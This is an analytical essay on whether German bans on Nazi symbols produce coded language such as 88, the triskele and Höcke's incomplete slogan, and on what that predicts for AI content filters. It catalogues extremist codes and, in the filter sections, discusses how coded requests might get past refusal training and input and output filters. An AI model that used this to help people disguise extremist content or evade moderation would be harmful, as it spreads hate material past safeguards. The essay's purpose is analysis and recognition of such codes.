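# Do bans on extremist symbols produce coded language, and what does that predict for AI content filters?

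## The question and the terms it needs

German criminal law bans displaying a swastika in public, except for protected uses such as teaching and art. Some German right-wing extremists instead display a triskele, an old three-armed figure that also appears in the coats of arms of various towns and regions. They print it in black on a white disc against a red background, as the swastika appears on the Nazi flag. *Rechtsextremismus* (2022), a guide to extremist signs from Germany's domestic intelligence service, the Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz, describes the triskele as a substitute for the banned swastika.

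Since the years after 1945, Germany and Austria have had symbol bans, laws that punish public use of an organisation's emblems, slogans, salutes or uniforms. Parts of the far right in both countries use coded language, meaning words, numbers, images or gestures that carry an extremist meaning to insiders but look harmless or ambiguous to everyone else. Many people conclude that bans only lead extremists to use code. Companies that offer generative AI, systems that produce text or images on request, use content filters, which automatically block, remove or refuse certain material. If the conclusion about bans is right, filters might be expected to have the same effect. Whether that inference is sound depends on what the bans did and how far a filter resembles a ban.

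### Three claims in one sentence

The saying that bans only drive extremism into code bundles together three claims:

- Coded forms appear after a ban.
- The ban caused them.
- The coded forms restore what the ban took away.

Hardly anyone disputes that codes appear. A dated collection of signs is enough to show it, and German authorities publish several. *Augen auf*, a guide from the intelligence service of the state of Saxony (Landesamt für Verfassungsschutz Sachsen), reports numerous new signs and seemingly innocuous slogans that make extremist symbolism harder to recognise.

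Causation is harder to establish, because it requires some idea of what the same people would have done without the ban. The digits of the number 28 stand for the second and eighth letters of the alphabet. The Bundesamt describes it as the replacement for "B & H", the abbreviation of Blood & Honour, a neo-Nazi music network whose German division the federal interior ministry banned in September 2000. That description is about as close as such a guide comes to a causal statement. But the Bundesamt gives no date for the first use of 28, and if supporters already wrote it before 2000, the ban increased the use of an existing code rather than creating a new one. The number 14 is even weaker evidence that bans create codes. It refers to a racist slogan of fourteen words by David Lane, a member of the American terrorist group The Order, and it reached Germany from a country that had never banned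 the slogan.

Extremists also disguise themselves where no ban applies. According to the Bundesamt, the shaven heads, combat boots and bomber jackets of earlier decades have largely given way to ordinary streetwear with discreet codes, because the scene has deliberately stopped setting itself apart from the mainstream. No symbol ban covered the haircut or the jacket, but people can have as much reason to hide their affiliation from an employer or a neighbour as from a prosecutor.

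Whether codes undo a ban depends on what the ban took away. Landgericht Halle's *Verurteilungen des Herrn Björn U. Höcke wegen Verwendens von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), a press release from a regional court in eastern Germany, summarises the courts' view of the law's purpose. The ban is meant to prevent the revival of the organisations behind the symbols and to avoid any appearance that the country tolerates efforts against its constitution. Verfassungsblog's *Kommunikatives Tabu ohne Zukunft?* (2024) describes the intended result as a "communicative taboo" that is becoming harder to maintain.

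Part of what wearers of the symbols lose is an audience. According to the Saxon service, open display announces to outsiders that extremists are present and proud of it. A sign that outsiders fail to recognise cannot do this. Vielfalt-Mediathek's educational flyer *Enttarnt!* (2021) describes the abbreviations and hidden allusions of today's far right as something only initiates can decode. The audience a message loses in this way is its legibility cost. The wearer gains cover, since neighbours who miss the sign will not object to it, but cover does not replace public presence.

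A recent case shows that a coded form can appear without restoring what the ban took from its user. Björn Höcke leads the parliamentary group of the right-wing party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) in the state of Thuringia. In May 2021 he ended a campaign speech with "Alles für Deutschland" ("Everything for Germany"), a slogan of the SA, the Nazi party's paramilitary force, and prosecutors charged him. In December 2023, before that trial, he told an audience of at least 200 in a pub in Gera about the case. He said "Alles für" and gestured to the crowd, and some people shouted "Deutschland". Prosecutors alleged that he was testing the boundaries, according to DW's *German court fines AfD's Höcke over 2nd use of Nazi slogan* (2024), and a court fined him €16,900 for the Gera incident. The Bundesgerichtshof (BGH, 2025), Germany's highest criminal court, upheld the conviction and attributed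 the audience's shout to him.

So Höcke's use of the incomplete slogan followed the prosecution of the complete one, and leaving it incomplete did not let him use it without penalty. The slogan did get publicity, however. The people in the pub heard all three words, someone posted a video, and the press covered both trials heavily. In the first trial, Höcke's lawyer argued that most people had forgotten the slogan until the prosecution made it known again, Nordot reported. He was defending a client, and even if he was right, it was the trial that revived the slogan, not the code. The courts also found that Höcke wanted to make the slogan sayable again, which is closer to a public challenge than to concealment.

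Displacement occurs when people replace open expression of an idea with coded expression of it. The idea may instead disappear from public view, and either change can be partial, with some open expression continuing. Walsroder Zeitung's *AfD-Politiker Rau wegen „Alles für Deutschland"-Post verurteilt* reports that in November 2026 a court in Burg declared final a penalty order against another AfD state legislator, Phillipp-Anders Rau, over a post with the full slogan. A long list of codes therefore reveals little about displacement, which depends on how much open expression stopped and how much of it came back in code.

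### Five kinds of coded form

Coded forms differ in what they keep of the banned original. A look-alike symbol keeps the shape but alters it just enough to differ from the banned sign while still recalling it. The standard German example is the Kühnen salute, named after the neo-Nazi leader Michael Kühnen, in which the thumb and two fingers spread from the fist to form a W for *Widerstand* (resistance). German law also bans signs that people could confuse with a banned one, and the Bundesamt lists the gesture as punishable because it resembles the Hitler salute.

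Number and letter codes keep the name or phrase but change how it is written. In 18 and 88, the digits stand for letters, giving the initials of Adolf Hitler and of "Heil Hitler". Some codes barely conceal their meaning. The Bundesamt shows clothing with the letters HKN KRZ, which most German readers will complete to *Hakenkreuz* (swastika). People who wear it can show their allegiance without, in the Bundesamt's assessment, committing a criminal offence.

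Extremists can borrow a legal symbol without altering it. The German Empire's war flag of 1867 to 1921 is legal to fly, although police may seize it where it contributes to a concrete danger, while the war flag of 1935 to 1945, which bears a swastika, is illegal. Extremists who carry the older flag rely on its associations and on people expecting to see it among extremists. A collector can hang the same flag at home without any extremist meaning, so a borrowed symbol offers better deniability than a look-alike.

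Allusive or incomplete slogans leave the audience to supply the missing part, as Höcke's did in Gera. A speaker can also do this by changing one term in a known slogan. When Saxony's interior ministry banned the group Nationale Sozialisten Döbeln in 2013, it cited the slogan "Die Demokraten sind unser Unglück" ("The democrats are our misfortune"), modelled on a Nazi slogan about the Jews. The ministry noted that the group avoided the usual Nazi symbols in public and used Nazi vocabulary instead.

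The last term is rebranding, the return of a banned organisation's members or programme under a new name and emblem. Bavaria banned the Fränkische Aktionsfront in January 2004. In the autumn of 2008 a network called Freies Netz Süd appeared with many of the same people, especially in leading positions, and Bavaria banned it in 2014 as a substitute for the earlier group. Rebranding keeps an organisation going, so it can restore things that a number on a T-shirt cannot, such as meetings and a chain of command.

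These forms can overlap. The triskele is a borrowed sign with a long history of innocent use, and the black, white and red colouring also makes it a look-alike.

### Hiding from people and hiding from machines

A dog whistle is an expression with an ordinary meaning for the general public and a second meaning for an in-group, so human outsiders can read it and miss the message. For example, "Clown World" sounds like a general complaint about the state of things, but in the far-right memes that the Bundesamt documents, it is a term of contempt for democratic, pluralist society.

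Algospeak, by contrast, is wording that people change so that automated moderation misses it but human readers still understand it. In the best-known example, which is unrelated to extremism, social media users write "unalive" for "kill" or "dead" because they expect software to suppress posts with the usual words. The intended readers soon work out the meaning, so the change makes posts only slightly harder to understand, at least as long as people can understand much more than software can detect.

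People devised most of the codes in the German record with human readers in mind, such as police officers, judges, passers-by and fellow extremists, so the record applies less directly to filters. A program can list more dog whistles than nearly any citizen knows and still miss a respelling that any teenager reads at once. As software improves, codes meant to evade filters become more like codes meant to evade people. If a system interprets language about as well as human readers do, wording that is plain to them won't get past it, so evading it requires wording obscure enough to lose part of the human audience too.

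### Where AI filters sit

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a recruitment poster with a banned emblem. The request can fail at several stages, which work differently.

Refusal training changes the model itself. Developers train it on example requests paired with the responses they want, some of them refusals, until it declines requests similar to the refused ones on its own. The outcome depends on how the model processes the request as a whole. Input and output filters are separate programs. An input filter checks the user's request before the model receives it, and an output filter checks what the model has produced before it reaches the user. Output filters matter especially for images, because a request with no suspicious words can still result in a picture with a swastika on an armband.

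If the poster gets through, the user may post it on a social network, which a different company moderates. That company can see the image, the account's history and the comments, but normally not the request that produced the image. Services combine these layers in different ways, and someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can leave out the input and output filters, so that only the refusal training and the later moderation remain.

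The position of the filter affects what a code has to achieve. On a social network, a coded post succeeds if human followers understand it and the moderation software fails to detect it. A coded request to a generative model succeeds only if the model interprets the code correctly and every check misses it. These requirements conflict when the model itself does the refusing, because a code too obscure to trigger a refusal may well be too obscure to produce the output the user wants. A weak input filter in front of a capable model removes this conflict, since the filter can miss a code that the model interprets correctly.

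### Matching a list and judging meaning

The simplest filter compares material with a list of forbidden words, phrases or images. It is cheap to run and predictable, and anyone with the list can check its decisions. It misses whatever is not on the list, and it produces false positives, meaning legitimate material that a law or filter wrongly catches. A filter that blocked "88" would also block birth years and mentions of a piano's 88 keys. Filtering images causes the same problem. A Bavarian court pointed out in 1998 that the so-called life rune, a sign the SA used, also appears in death notices and marks the aerial socket on radios.

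The alternative is to judge what the material means in context, which depends on who is addressing whom and for what purpose. This can separate a history worksheet from a recruitment poster even when both contain the same emblem, and it can catch a code that no one has listed yet. But it requires knowledge of the code and the situation, and its mistakes are harder to predict.

German courts first decide whether something is a banned symbol, much as if checking a list, and then consider the context. The words "Alles für Deutschland" are innocuous by themselves, and other organisations may have used them, but Landgericht Halle reports that the BGH considers neither point relevant at the first step, because making the definition depend on the circumstances of use would make the law uncertain. At the second step, the court asks whether the use served teaching, art, news reporting or a similar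 purpose. Höcke's defence failed at this step. The BGH held that he had mentioned his own trial only to introduce the slogan and had wanted the audience to complete it.

Höcke's own words at the end of that passage in Gera contained no banned phrase, so a filter that compared them with a list of slogans would have found no match. The judges had a video that recorded his tone of voice, the inviting gesture and the crowd's reply, and they knew about the earlier charge.

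## What theories of signalling predict when open expression is punished

A ban makes open expression riskier. People who still want to reach their own side can accept the risk, switch to a code or keep quiet. The political philosopher Leo Strauss gave an early account of coding in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (essay 1941, book 1952). He argued that persecution cannot stop a careful author from publishing forbidden views, because the author can write between the lines. Most of the text is conventional enough to satisfy a censor, and a few odd passages alert the intended readers. Such a book reaches strangers, unlike a private conversation, and its author avoids the punishment for stating the same views openly.

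Strauss's argument assumes that careless readers miss the hidden teaching and that attentive readers are mostly trustworthy. That does not fit an intelligence service that employs people to study extremist material. He also assumed that the censor has to follow legal procedure and prove what the author meant, which fits a German criminal court better. Strauss was writing about philosophers, who did not need most of their readers to understand them. A political movement that wants many supporters loses more by being obscure.

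### When covert signals win

The first formal model of the subject came out of research on cooperation. Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath (2018), in *The Evolution of Covert Signaling*, asked how people can find others like themselves without antagonising everyone else. They define a covert signal as one that its intended audience receives accurately but that is obscure to others. They give dog whistles as an example but think humour is a much more common one.

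Each round of the model has two stages. In the first, people send signals and form attitudes to one another. An open signal reaches a fraction of everyone and reveals whether sender and receiver are alike. A covert signal reaches a smaller fraction of similar people, and dissimilar people never notice it. Receivers like those they know to be similar and dislike those they know to be dissimilar. When they notice no signal from someone, "generous" receivers stay neutral, while "churlish" ones dislike that person.

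In the second stage, people interact. Sometimes they choose their partners, and only similar pairs benefit. At other times they have to work with whoever is there, as when a teacher assigns two students to a joint project, and anyone whose partner dislikes them loses out. Strategies that do better become more common, for instance because people copy those who succeed, so the model doesn't require anyone to work out which strategy is best.

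When people choose their partners freely, open signals always outcompete covert ones because they sort people better. When people can't choose their partners, covert signals outcompete open ones as long as enough receivers are neutral towards strangers. Specifically, the probability that a receiver dislikes a stranger who gives no apparent signal must stay below (1 − s)/(1 − gs), where s is the share of people who are similar to the sender and g is the reach of a covert signal among them relative to an open one. With s = 0.1 and g = 0.25, that limit is about 92%. If 80% of people are similar, with g unchanged, it falls to 25%, since the sender has few people to hide from and loses more by going unrecognised. Most real settings mix the two kinds of interaction. In the combined model, either kind of signal can replace the other, or both can persist.

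Covert signals become more advantageous as being disliked becomes more harmful, but only up to a point. Smaldino and colleagues found that where similar people are common enough, even a steep increase in that harm does not make covert signals prevail. In their model, the harm comes entirely from dissimilar people, whereas a symbol ban adds punishment by the state. An activist in a village full of sympathisers has little to fear from the neighbours, but a prosecutor who learns of a swastika on the activist's barn can bring charges however many neighbours approve. A ban can therefore create a reason to use code where social disapproval would not.

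Smaldino and Turner (2020), in *Covert signaling is an adaptive communication strategy in diverse populations*, developed the theory with another evolutionary model. They argue that three conditions favour covert signals: signallers are generous towards strangers, being discovered is harmful, and people have limited ability to choose their partners. They expect covert signalling to be more common in "invisible" minorities, whose members rarely meet by chance. Neo-Nazis who wear ordinary streetwear are one such minority.

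The theory predicts that extremists will use open symbols where they can choose their company, such as at a closed concert or in a private chat group, and code in mixed company. If a count finds fewer swastikas on the street, some of the people who displayed them there may have moved to private settings instead of adopting a code or giving up the symbol.

These models are of little use for studying recruitment. The 2018 model holds the degree of similarity in the population fixed, so signals never persuade anyone. It also assumes that outsiders never decode covert signals and that nobody can stay silent. Smaldino and colleagues report that letting outsiders detect some covert signals does not change the analysis qualitatively, but say it might allow a "quiet" strategy to spread.

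In *Strategic identity signaling in heterogeneous networks* (2022), van der Does, Galesic and colleagues tested the theory on 481 politically engaged Americans. They collected tweets from strongly partisan accounts before the 2020 presidential election and had people of different political leanings rate them. They classed a tweet as covert if the author's own side and outsiders reacted to it very differently. Participants then chose tweets from their own side to share with an audience of ten. They earned a cent for each like and lost either half a cent or a cent for each dislike.

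The covert tweets turned out to be leaky. By the team's estimates, an open tweet drew a reaction from 80% of allies and 80% of opponents. A covert one won likes from 60% of allies but still drew dislikes from 50% of opponents. With k opponents in the audience and a cost of c cents per dislike, the expected earnings from each kind of tweet are:

- Open: 0.8(10 − k) − 0.8kc
- Covert: 0.6(10 − k) − 0.5kc

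At a cent per dislike, covert tweets pay better when at least five of the ten are opponents. At half a cent, the threshold rises to six.

Participants shared a higher proportion of covert tweets as the number of opponents rose, and those who did so earned more. However, the amount a dislike cost them made no significant difference. This is relevant because bans mainly change the penalty for open expression. But the two cost conditions differed by at most 20 cents in total, so we can infer little from the experiment about how people respond to a fine or a criminal record. Participants also did not adjust their proportion of covert tweets when the outgroup consisted of more moderate or more radical members of their own side.

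Participants also shared about 5.4 fewer tweets per round when the number of opponents rose from one to nine, mostly because they dropped open tweets and kept a few covert ones. Sharing less made sense given the team's figures. With nine opponents and a cent lost per dislike, even a covert tweet loses 3.9 cents on average, and participants could avoid that loss by sharing nothing. Van der Does and colleagues suggest that future models should include the decision whether to signal at all.

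### A worked example with a penalty

A simple calculation shows how a legal penalty changes the choice. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real case. A speaker addresses N sympathisers and values reaching each of them at v. Authorities punish an open symbol with probability p, at a cost c to the speaker. They punish a code with a lower probability q, at the same cost, and only a share r of the sympathisers understands it. Open use is then worth Nv − pc, and code is worth rNv − qc. Code beats open use when

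(p − q)c > (1 − r)Nv

The left side is the punishment the speaker can expect to avoid by using the code. The right side is the legibility cost.

Suppose a message reaches 1,000 people (N), the speaker gains 1 unit from each person who understands it (v), and 60% of them understand the coded version (r). The chance of punishment is 10% for speaking openly (p) and 1% for using the code (q). The speaker gives up 400 units by using the code, so it is better than speaking openly only when the penalty (c) exceeds about 4,400 units. Silence is worth 0 at any penalty.

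| Cost of punishment (c) | Open symbol | Code | Silence | Best choice | Sympathisers reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 700 | 570 | 0 | Open symbol | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 0 | Code | 600 |
| 70,000 | −6,000 | −100 | 0 | Silence | 0 |

In the middle row, the ban has produced the code, as its critics complain, but it has also cut the audience from 1,000 to 600.

Silence is the speaker's best choice when the expected penalty exceeds the value of speaking both openly (pc > Nv) and in code (qc > rNv). In the example, this happens above a penalty of 60,000. Code is the best choice at some penalty only if q/p is smaller than r, meaning that switching to code reduces the risk by a larger proportion than it reduces the audience. Here the code carries a tenth of the risk and keeps 60% of the audience, so it is the best choice over a wide range of penalties. If the police learned the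 code and q rose to 0.07, the code would carry 70% of the risk for 60% of the audience, and a speaker facing rising penalties would go straight from open use to silence.

Better detection of codes therefore leads to silence only where the penalty is high enough to deter open use. At a penalty of c = 6,000 and a detection probability of q = 0.01, the speaker uses the code, which is worth 540, rather than the open symbol, which is worth 400. If q rises to 0.07, the code is worth only 180, and the speaker does better returning to the open symbol.

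The calculation treats r and q as independent, but they probably are not. A speaker who explains a code widely enough for every sympathiser to understand it also explains it to the police. Tests on language models can measure how closely legibility and detection move together. The calculation also leaves out bystanders, although the German ban is partly meant to maintain a taboo among them.

Punishment can also have benefits for the speaker. Höcke's trials brought publicity to his slogan, which lowers the effective c for a speaker who welcomes the attention. Punishment can also make a display more convincing, because a person who accepts a fine for showing a symbol gives stronger evidence of commitment than one who uses a low-risk code. Macanovic et al. (2024), in *Signals of belonging*, simulated groups with conflicting interests and found that norms of costly signalling emerged in the minority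 groups that benefited most from cooperating among themselves. If extremist groups behave like those simulated minorities, a ban could make an open swastika more valuable to the most committed members while deterring everyone else.

### How listeners recover the second meaning

Saul (2018), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language*, argues that some dog whistles influence people who do not notice them, whereas this section has so far counted a listener who fails to understand a code as lost. Saul calls these dog whistles covert and distinguishes them from overt ones, which their target audience recognises as messages. Confusingly, Saul's overt dog whistle is a covert signal in the terminology of the models above.

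Saul's example of an overt, intentional dog whistle is the phrase "wonder-working power" in George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union speech. Most listeners heard ordinary political rhetoric, but fundamentalist Christians knew the phrase as an expression for the power of Christ and could conclude that Bush was one of them. Most German codes are also of this kind; someone who wears an 88, for example, wants other neo-Nazis to recognise it.

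Saul takes her example of a covert, intentional dog whistle from the political scientist Tali Mendelberg's analysis of an advertisement from the 1988 presidential campaign. It attacked the Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, over Willie Horton, a prisoner who had committed a rape and a stabbing while on temporary release. The advertisement never mentioned race, but its photograph showed that Horton was black. The more voters saw of it, the more strongly their racial resentment predicted support for Dukakis's opponent. That link weakened after the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson publicly called the advertisement racist. The advertisement had apparently worked best on people who did not realise that race was influencing them.

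A survey experiment that Saul cites found something similar by adding two words to a question. Researchers asked whether the government should spend money on antipoverty programmes or on prisons for "violent criminals", but for half the respondents the phrase was "violent inner city criminals". Respondents' racial attitudes predicted their answers only when the question included "inner city".

Nobody has to decode a covert dog whistle, so it doesn't make a message harder to understand in the usual sense. Saul stresses that covert dog whistles generally bring existing attitudes to bear on a decision without changing them. They can win votes from people who would reject an openly racist appeal. But they give their audience no group to recognise or join, which makes them much less useful to a banned organisation that wants its supporters to know it still exists.

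People can also pass on a dog whistle without knowing it. Saul calls this unintentional, and calls repetitions that extend the original's reach "amplifiers", as when news programmes replayed the Horton advertisement in reports on negative campaigning. Similarly, someone who posts the far-right meme "Clown World" as a general complaint may look like an ally to extremists. Each innocent use also protects extremists by making their denials more believable.

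In *Signaling without Saying*, the linguists Henderson and McCready give a more detailed account of how the second meaning is conveyed. They start from social meaning, which is what a speaker's choice of words indicates about the kind of person they are. They think dog whistles don't fit the usual model of indirect speech, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In that model, a hearer notices that a remark is oddly irrelevant or uninformative and works out what the speaker must mean.

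*Dogwhistles, ideology and trust* (McCready, 2020) proposes two types of dog whistle. An identifying dog whistle covertly signals that the speaker has a certain persona, meaning a recognisable social type such as a devout evangelical. With an enriching dog whistle, the hearer recognises the persona and then uses it to find an additional meaning in the words. The Döbeln group's slogan, "The democrats are our misfortune", can illustrate both. A listener who knows the Nazi original recognises speakers who identify with it, and can then hear the original's hatred in what appears to be a complaint about democrats.

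This account helps to explain why coded language is harder to understand than open speech, since both steps require knowledge that the words do not supply. McCready also argues that dog whistles need some degree of convention, so a new code cannot work well until enough people have learned it, and a speaker who keeps changing codes to stay ahead of the police keeps losing part of the audience. The account also implies that the same words may mean less to a judge or potential recruit who knows nothing about the speaker.

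### Rival predictions about recruitment

One prediction is that codes strengthen a group and attract newcomers. Understanding a code shows inside knowledge. Smaldino and colleagues make this point about jokes, which they compare to digital signatures because only someone who shares the background information can produce or understand them. A half-hidden sign may also make outsiders curious. Fus Holmedal (2026) argues that plausible deniability helps manipulative political speech spread and seem more acceptable, which would let a code spread in places where a swastika could not.

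There is some evidence that codes travel outwards. In *Who leads?*, Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues studied dog whistles in two Swedish online communities, Flashback and Familjeliv. Dog whistles appeared in Flashback, the more radical of the two, before they appeared in Familjeliv, and the reverse did not hold. But people can pick up an expression without joining a group, and some may not know what it means. Better evidence that codes recruit members would be people who first encountered a group through its code, looked up the meaning and then joined, provided that codes brought in more people this way than open symbols do where they are legal. The claim about group identity needs different evidence, such as that members of groups that rely on code stay longer or take greater risks for one another than members of comparable groups that do not.

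The opposing prediction is that codes reduce recruitment. In the worked example, 60% of sympathisers understand the code, but people who are not yet sympathisers would understand it less often. The people a movement needs in order to grow are therefore the least likely to understand its message. If this is right, a ban should reduce the number of newcomers more than it reduces existing membership, compared with similar places that have no ban. Those who still join should mostly come through friends or relatives, who can explain the signs in person. This prediction and the one it opposes could both be partly right, since a group can become smaller and more tightly knit. A count of members would not distinguish between them, so researchers would need to know who joined, who left and how the newcomers found the group.

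A third prediction is that publicity tends to make a code easier for the in-group to understand but ruins its ability to hide the message from everyone else. Van der Does and colleagues mention "Let's go Brandon", a coded insult to President Biden that became so familiar that it no longer concealed anything. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes this kind of life cycle in terms of sensitivity, which is how reliably the in-group gets the message, and specificity, which is how reliably everyone else misses it.

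*Dynamics of covert signaling* (Dunivin and Smaldino, 2024) models what happens when outsiders have an incentive to learn covert signals. In the 2025 journal version, the model has three outcomes, depending on the risk and cost of detection. In saturation, all the signals become stable conventions. In cycling, new signals replace old ones as outsiders learn them. In suppression, informative signals never emerge.

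If codes are cycling, use of each one should drop after police or journalists explain it, and a replacement should appear soon afterwards. The number 88 does not fit that pattern well, since its meaning is widely known and the Bundesamt still listed it in its 2022 guide. That looks more like saturation, which makes sense if being recognised does the wearer little harm. Neighbours may know what the number means, but a prosecutor still has to show that displaying it breaks the law, so a widely understood code can still offer some legal protection. Suppression is the hardest outcome to observe, because a code that nobody adopts will not appear in the official guides. The best sign of it would be a lasting fall in open symbols with no matching rise in codes, private use or new organisations.

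## Germany's symbol ban and the court cases that tested its edges

The legal protection a code such as 88 gives its wearer depends on how German criminal law defines a banned symbol. Lawmakers and judges have changed that definition several times, sometimes because extremists had found signs just outside it.

Section 86 of Germany's Criminal Code lists banned organisations and punishes people who spread their propaganda, and section 86a punishes the use of their symbols. The list covers former Nazi organisations, parties that the Federal Constitutional Court has declared unconstitutional, associations under a final ban and, since September 2021, groups on an EU terrorism list. *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen* (Trips-Hebert, 2021), a survey of the case law for members of parliament, traces the ban on Nazi symbols to an assembly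 law of 1953. Parliament moved the ban into the Criminal Code in 1960, gave it its present number in 1968 and extended it in 1985 to people who make, stock or import such symbols.

### What the law punishes and why

Courts define a symbol as anything visible or audible that an organisation uses to draw attention to itself and its aims. The Code mentions flags, badges, parts of uniforms, slogans and greetings, and courts have added songs and portraits of Hitler. An organisation can adopt a sign it did not invent simply by using it, as the BGH (2025) confirmed in the first of the two Höcke cases.

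The offence requires use in public, at a meeting or in material the offender distributes. A Munich court found in 2009 that a tenant who hung pictures of Hitler in his own stairwell had not used them publicly. In 1997 an appeal court ruled the same way on a man who wore a ring with a banned symbol unobtrusively in the street. The models by Smaldino and colleagues predict that open symbols persist where people can choose their company, and the ban does not cover some of those settings.

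Offenders face a fine or up to three years in prison. A court can waive punishment where guilt is minor. If it imposes at least six months in prison, it can also bar the offender from public office for up to five years.

Prosecutors do not have to show that the symbol harmed or persuaded anyone, or that the user sympathises with the organisation. The BGH (2002) said the ban aims to banish these symbols from political life whatever the user intends. According to the court, the ban is meant to avoid any appearance of tolerance and to stop insiders from using the symbols to recognise one another and see themselves as a group, which could help revive the organisation. The second purpose applies even to a symbol that hardly any outsiders know.

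The law exempts uses that serve civic education, the defence against unconstitutional efforts, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, or similar purposes. Trips-Hebert thinks these exemptions might protect people who wear SS uniforms in a historical parade that includes many other period uniforms, but in 1979 the BGH refused to extend them to the mass sale of toy aircraft with swastikas.

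### Altered emblems

Until 1994, people could display a slightly altered Nazi emblem without breaking section 86a. Parliament then extended the section to signs "confusingly similar" to the originals. According to the BGH's 2002 summary of the reasons, lawmakers said that supporters of Nazi ideas had adjusted to the law by increasingly using slightly altered symbols as substitutes. Few official documents come closer to stating that the ban caused a code. But the lawmakers were arguing for a stricter law, and the BGH cited no figures on how common the altered emblems were before or after the original ban.

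The 2002 decision concerned a man who went to a weapons and collectors' fair wearing a sleeve patch, a black cloth triangle with a gold border and the word "Schlesien" (Silesia) in gold Gothic letters. The Hitler Youth had worn triangles of the same shape and size on the same arm, with the names of their own districts. A local court sentenced the man to three months in prison. The regional court acquitted him, reasoning that ordinary people no longer knew the original and so could not confuse the patch with it. Berlin's highest criminal court wanted to overturn the acquittal, but courts in Bavaria and Dresden had also required the original to be reasonably well known, so it referred the question to the BGH.

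The BGH held that a sign is confusingly similar if a viewer without special knowledge, who does not look closely, would see in it the typical features of the original. The lower courts had taken this imaginary viewer to represent what the public knows, but the BGH used the viewer only to determine how alike the two signs must be. Differences that only an expert would find after careful study are no defence. A few shared features are not enough to convict if someone who knows the original would not be reminded of it as a whole. Judges therefore compare the two shapes and do not need to survey what the public knows. The BGH added that a symbol's fame is hard to establish and can change very quickly with media coverage.

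The ruling did not settle practice everywhere. In 2021 Trips-Hebert, citing a 2005 book, still wrote that courts mostly declined to punish people who wore such triangles, because the public did not recognise the connection. That claim is hard to reconcile with the BGH's decision.

Clothing brands popular with the far right tested the same clause. The original logo of the label Thor Steinar combined several runes. A regional court in Neuruppin considered it illegal in 2004, but appeal courts in Brandenburg and Dresden disagreed in 2005 and 2008. Trips-Hebert's *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2009) reported that the company had adopted a new, legally safe logo because of the dispute. By his 2021 survey, the old logo was apparently in use again.

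This is better evidence of causation than a code that merely appears after a ban, because the sign changed while its legality was in doubt and apparently changed back after courts cleared it. But it concerns one company's trademark, and a business may respond to legal risk differently from an activist.

With other brands, the issue was the letters in the name. Lonsdale contains NSDA, four of the five letters of the Nazi party's abbreviation, NSDAP. Courts have mostly considered it legal, partly because the brand was long established and had no far-right background. Consdaple contains all five letters. A local court ruled against it in 2002, but an appeal court ruled in its favour in 2003.

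### Invented slogans, translations and numbers

Some neo-Nazis shouted "Ruhm und Ehre der Waffen-SS" ("Glory and honour to the Waffen-SS"), which praises the combat branch of the SS by name. The Waffen-SS never used the slogan. In 2002 an appeal court in Karlsruhe found it similar to "Blut und Ehre" ("Blood and honour"), a slogan of the Hitler Youth, and a local court in Leipzig thought it gave the impression of being a Waffen-SS symbol. The BGH rejected this approach in 2005, as did the Federal Constitutional Court in 2006, because a sign can be confusingly similar only to a symbol that really existed.

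The 2005 ruling looks odd beside the rulings on real slogans. An appeal court in Hamm found in 2002 that changing the SS motto "Meine Ehre heißt Treue" ("My honour is loyalty") to begin "Unsere Ehre" ("Our honour") did not make it legal. So a speaker who alters one word of a genuine motto can commit an offence under section 86a, while someone who openly glorifies the Waffen-SS in invented words does not. Trips-Hebert cites the critic Andreas Horsch, who argued that leaving out invented symbols makes the ban narrower than its purpose requires. The argument for the 2005 ruling is that speakers could not know in advance which words the law forbids if a slogan only had to sound like something the SS might have said.

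The Celtic cross raised a different problem, because many people use it innocently. A stylised version, an equal-armed cross in a ring, was also the emblem of a neo-Nazi organisation that the government banned in 1982. In 2008 the BGH decided that publicly displaying this version is generally punishable, even if nothing else in the display refers to the organisation. In 2025 it restated the rule for ambiguous signs, under which a display is exempt only if the circumstances clearly show that it does not conflict with the law's purpose. If the circumstances are unclear, the outward part of the offence is complete, but judges must examine with special care whether the person knew that the sign belonged to a banned organisation. Someone who wears the cross as jewellery without knowing this therefore has a defence, but it may take a trial to establish it.

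A year later the BGH decided that section 86a does not cover Nazi slogans in a foreign language, such as "Blood and Honour" for the Hitler Youth's "Blut und Ehre", reasoning that the German wording is part of what identifies the slogan. Using a banned organisation's name is not an offence either, unless the name appears as a symbol, for instance in distinctive lettering. The words "Blood & Honour" can thus be legal in plain type but illegal in the logo of the group's banned German division, which sets them in Gothic type and replaces the "&" with an angular triskele.

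Number codes resemble the original symbols even less. In both of his surveys, Trips-Hebert says section 86a does not cover 18, 88 or "14 Words", citing a legal dissertation rather than a BGH judgment. He adds that conduct that is legal under this section can still break other laws, such as the law against incitement to hatred.

The ban does not cover the number 88, so extremists can still use it to recognise one another. If the ban is partly meant to prevent that, it fails here. It does better at keeping Nazi emblems out of public view, because a passer-by who sees 88 on a jersey does not see a swastika, even if some passers-by know what the number means.

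Substitutes can also become illegal in their own right. The Bundesamt treats the Kühnen salute as a look-alike of the Hitler salute. Trips-Hebert instead cites the salute's connection with Kühnen's organisation, the Aktionsfront Nationaler Sozialisten/Nationale Aktivisten, which the authorities also banned. On that view, a replacement sign becomes illegal when the group that adopted it is banned.

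### Why Höcke answered for the crowd

The Höcke cases required no new rule about similarity, because the slogan at issue was the original. The harder issues were what he knew and, in the Gera case, whether he had used the slogan at all.

He gave the first speech on 29 May 2021 in Merseburg, Saxony-Anhalt, to about 250 people, including some protesters. It lasted about 22 minutes and ended with "everything for our homeland, everything for Saxony-Anhalt, everything for Germany". The first two phrases are legal. The regional court in Halle considered whether they softened the third and concluded that they built up to it and made it more memorable.

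Höcke, a former history teacher, said he would not have used the slogan if he had known it came from the SA. The judges did not believe him. The national press had covered an AfD politician who had to remove election posters with the slogan in 2017, and another who ended a speech with it in 2020. Höcke had also argued in a book for re-establishing Nazi-era expressions in small steps, and he had returned to the slogan in Gera while facing trial for using it.

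In Germany, a fine is set as a number of daily units, which depends on the seriousness of the offence, at an amount per unit that depends on the offender's income. For Merseburg the court imposed 100 units of €130, or €13,000. The court counted in his favour that many of his listeners probably did not know where the slogan came from.

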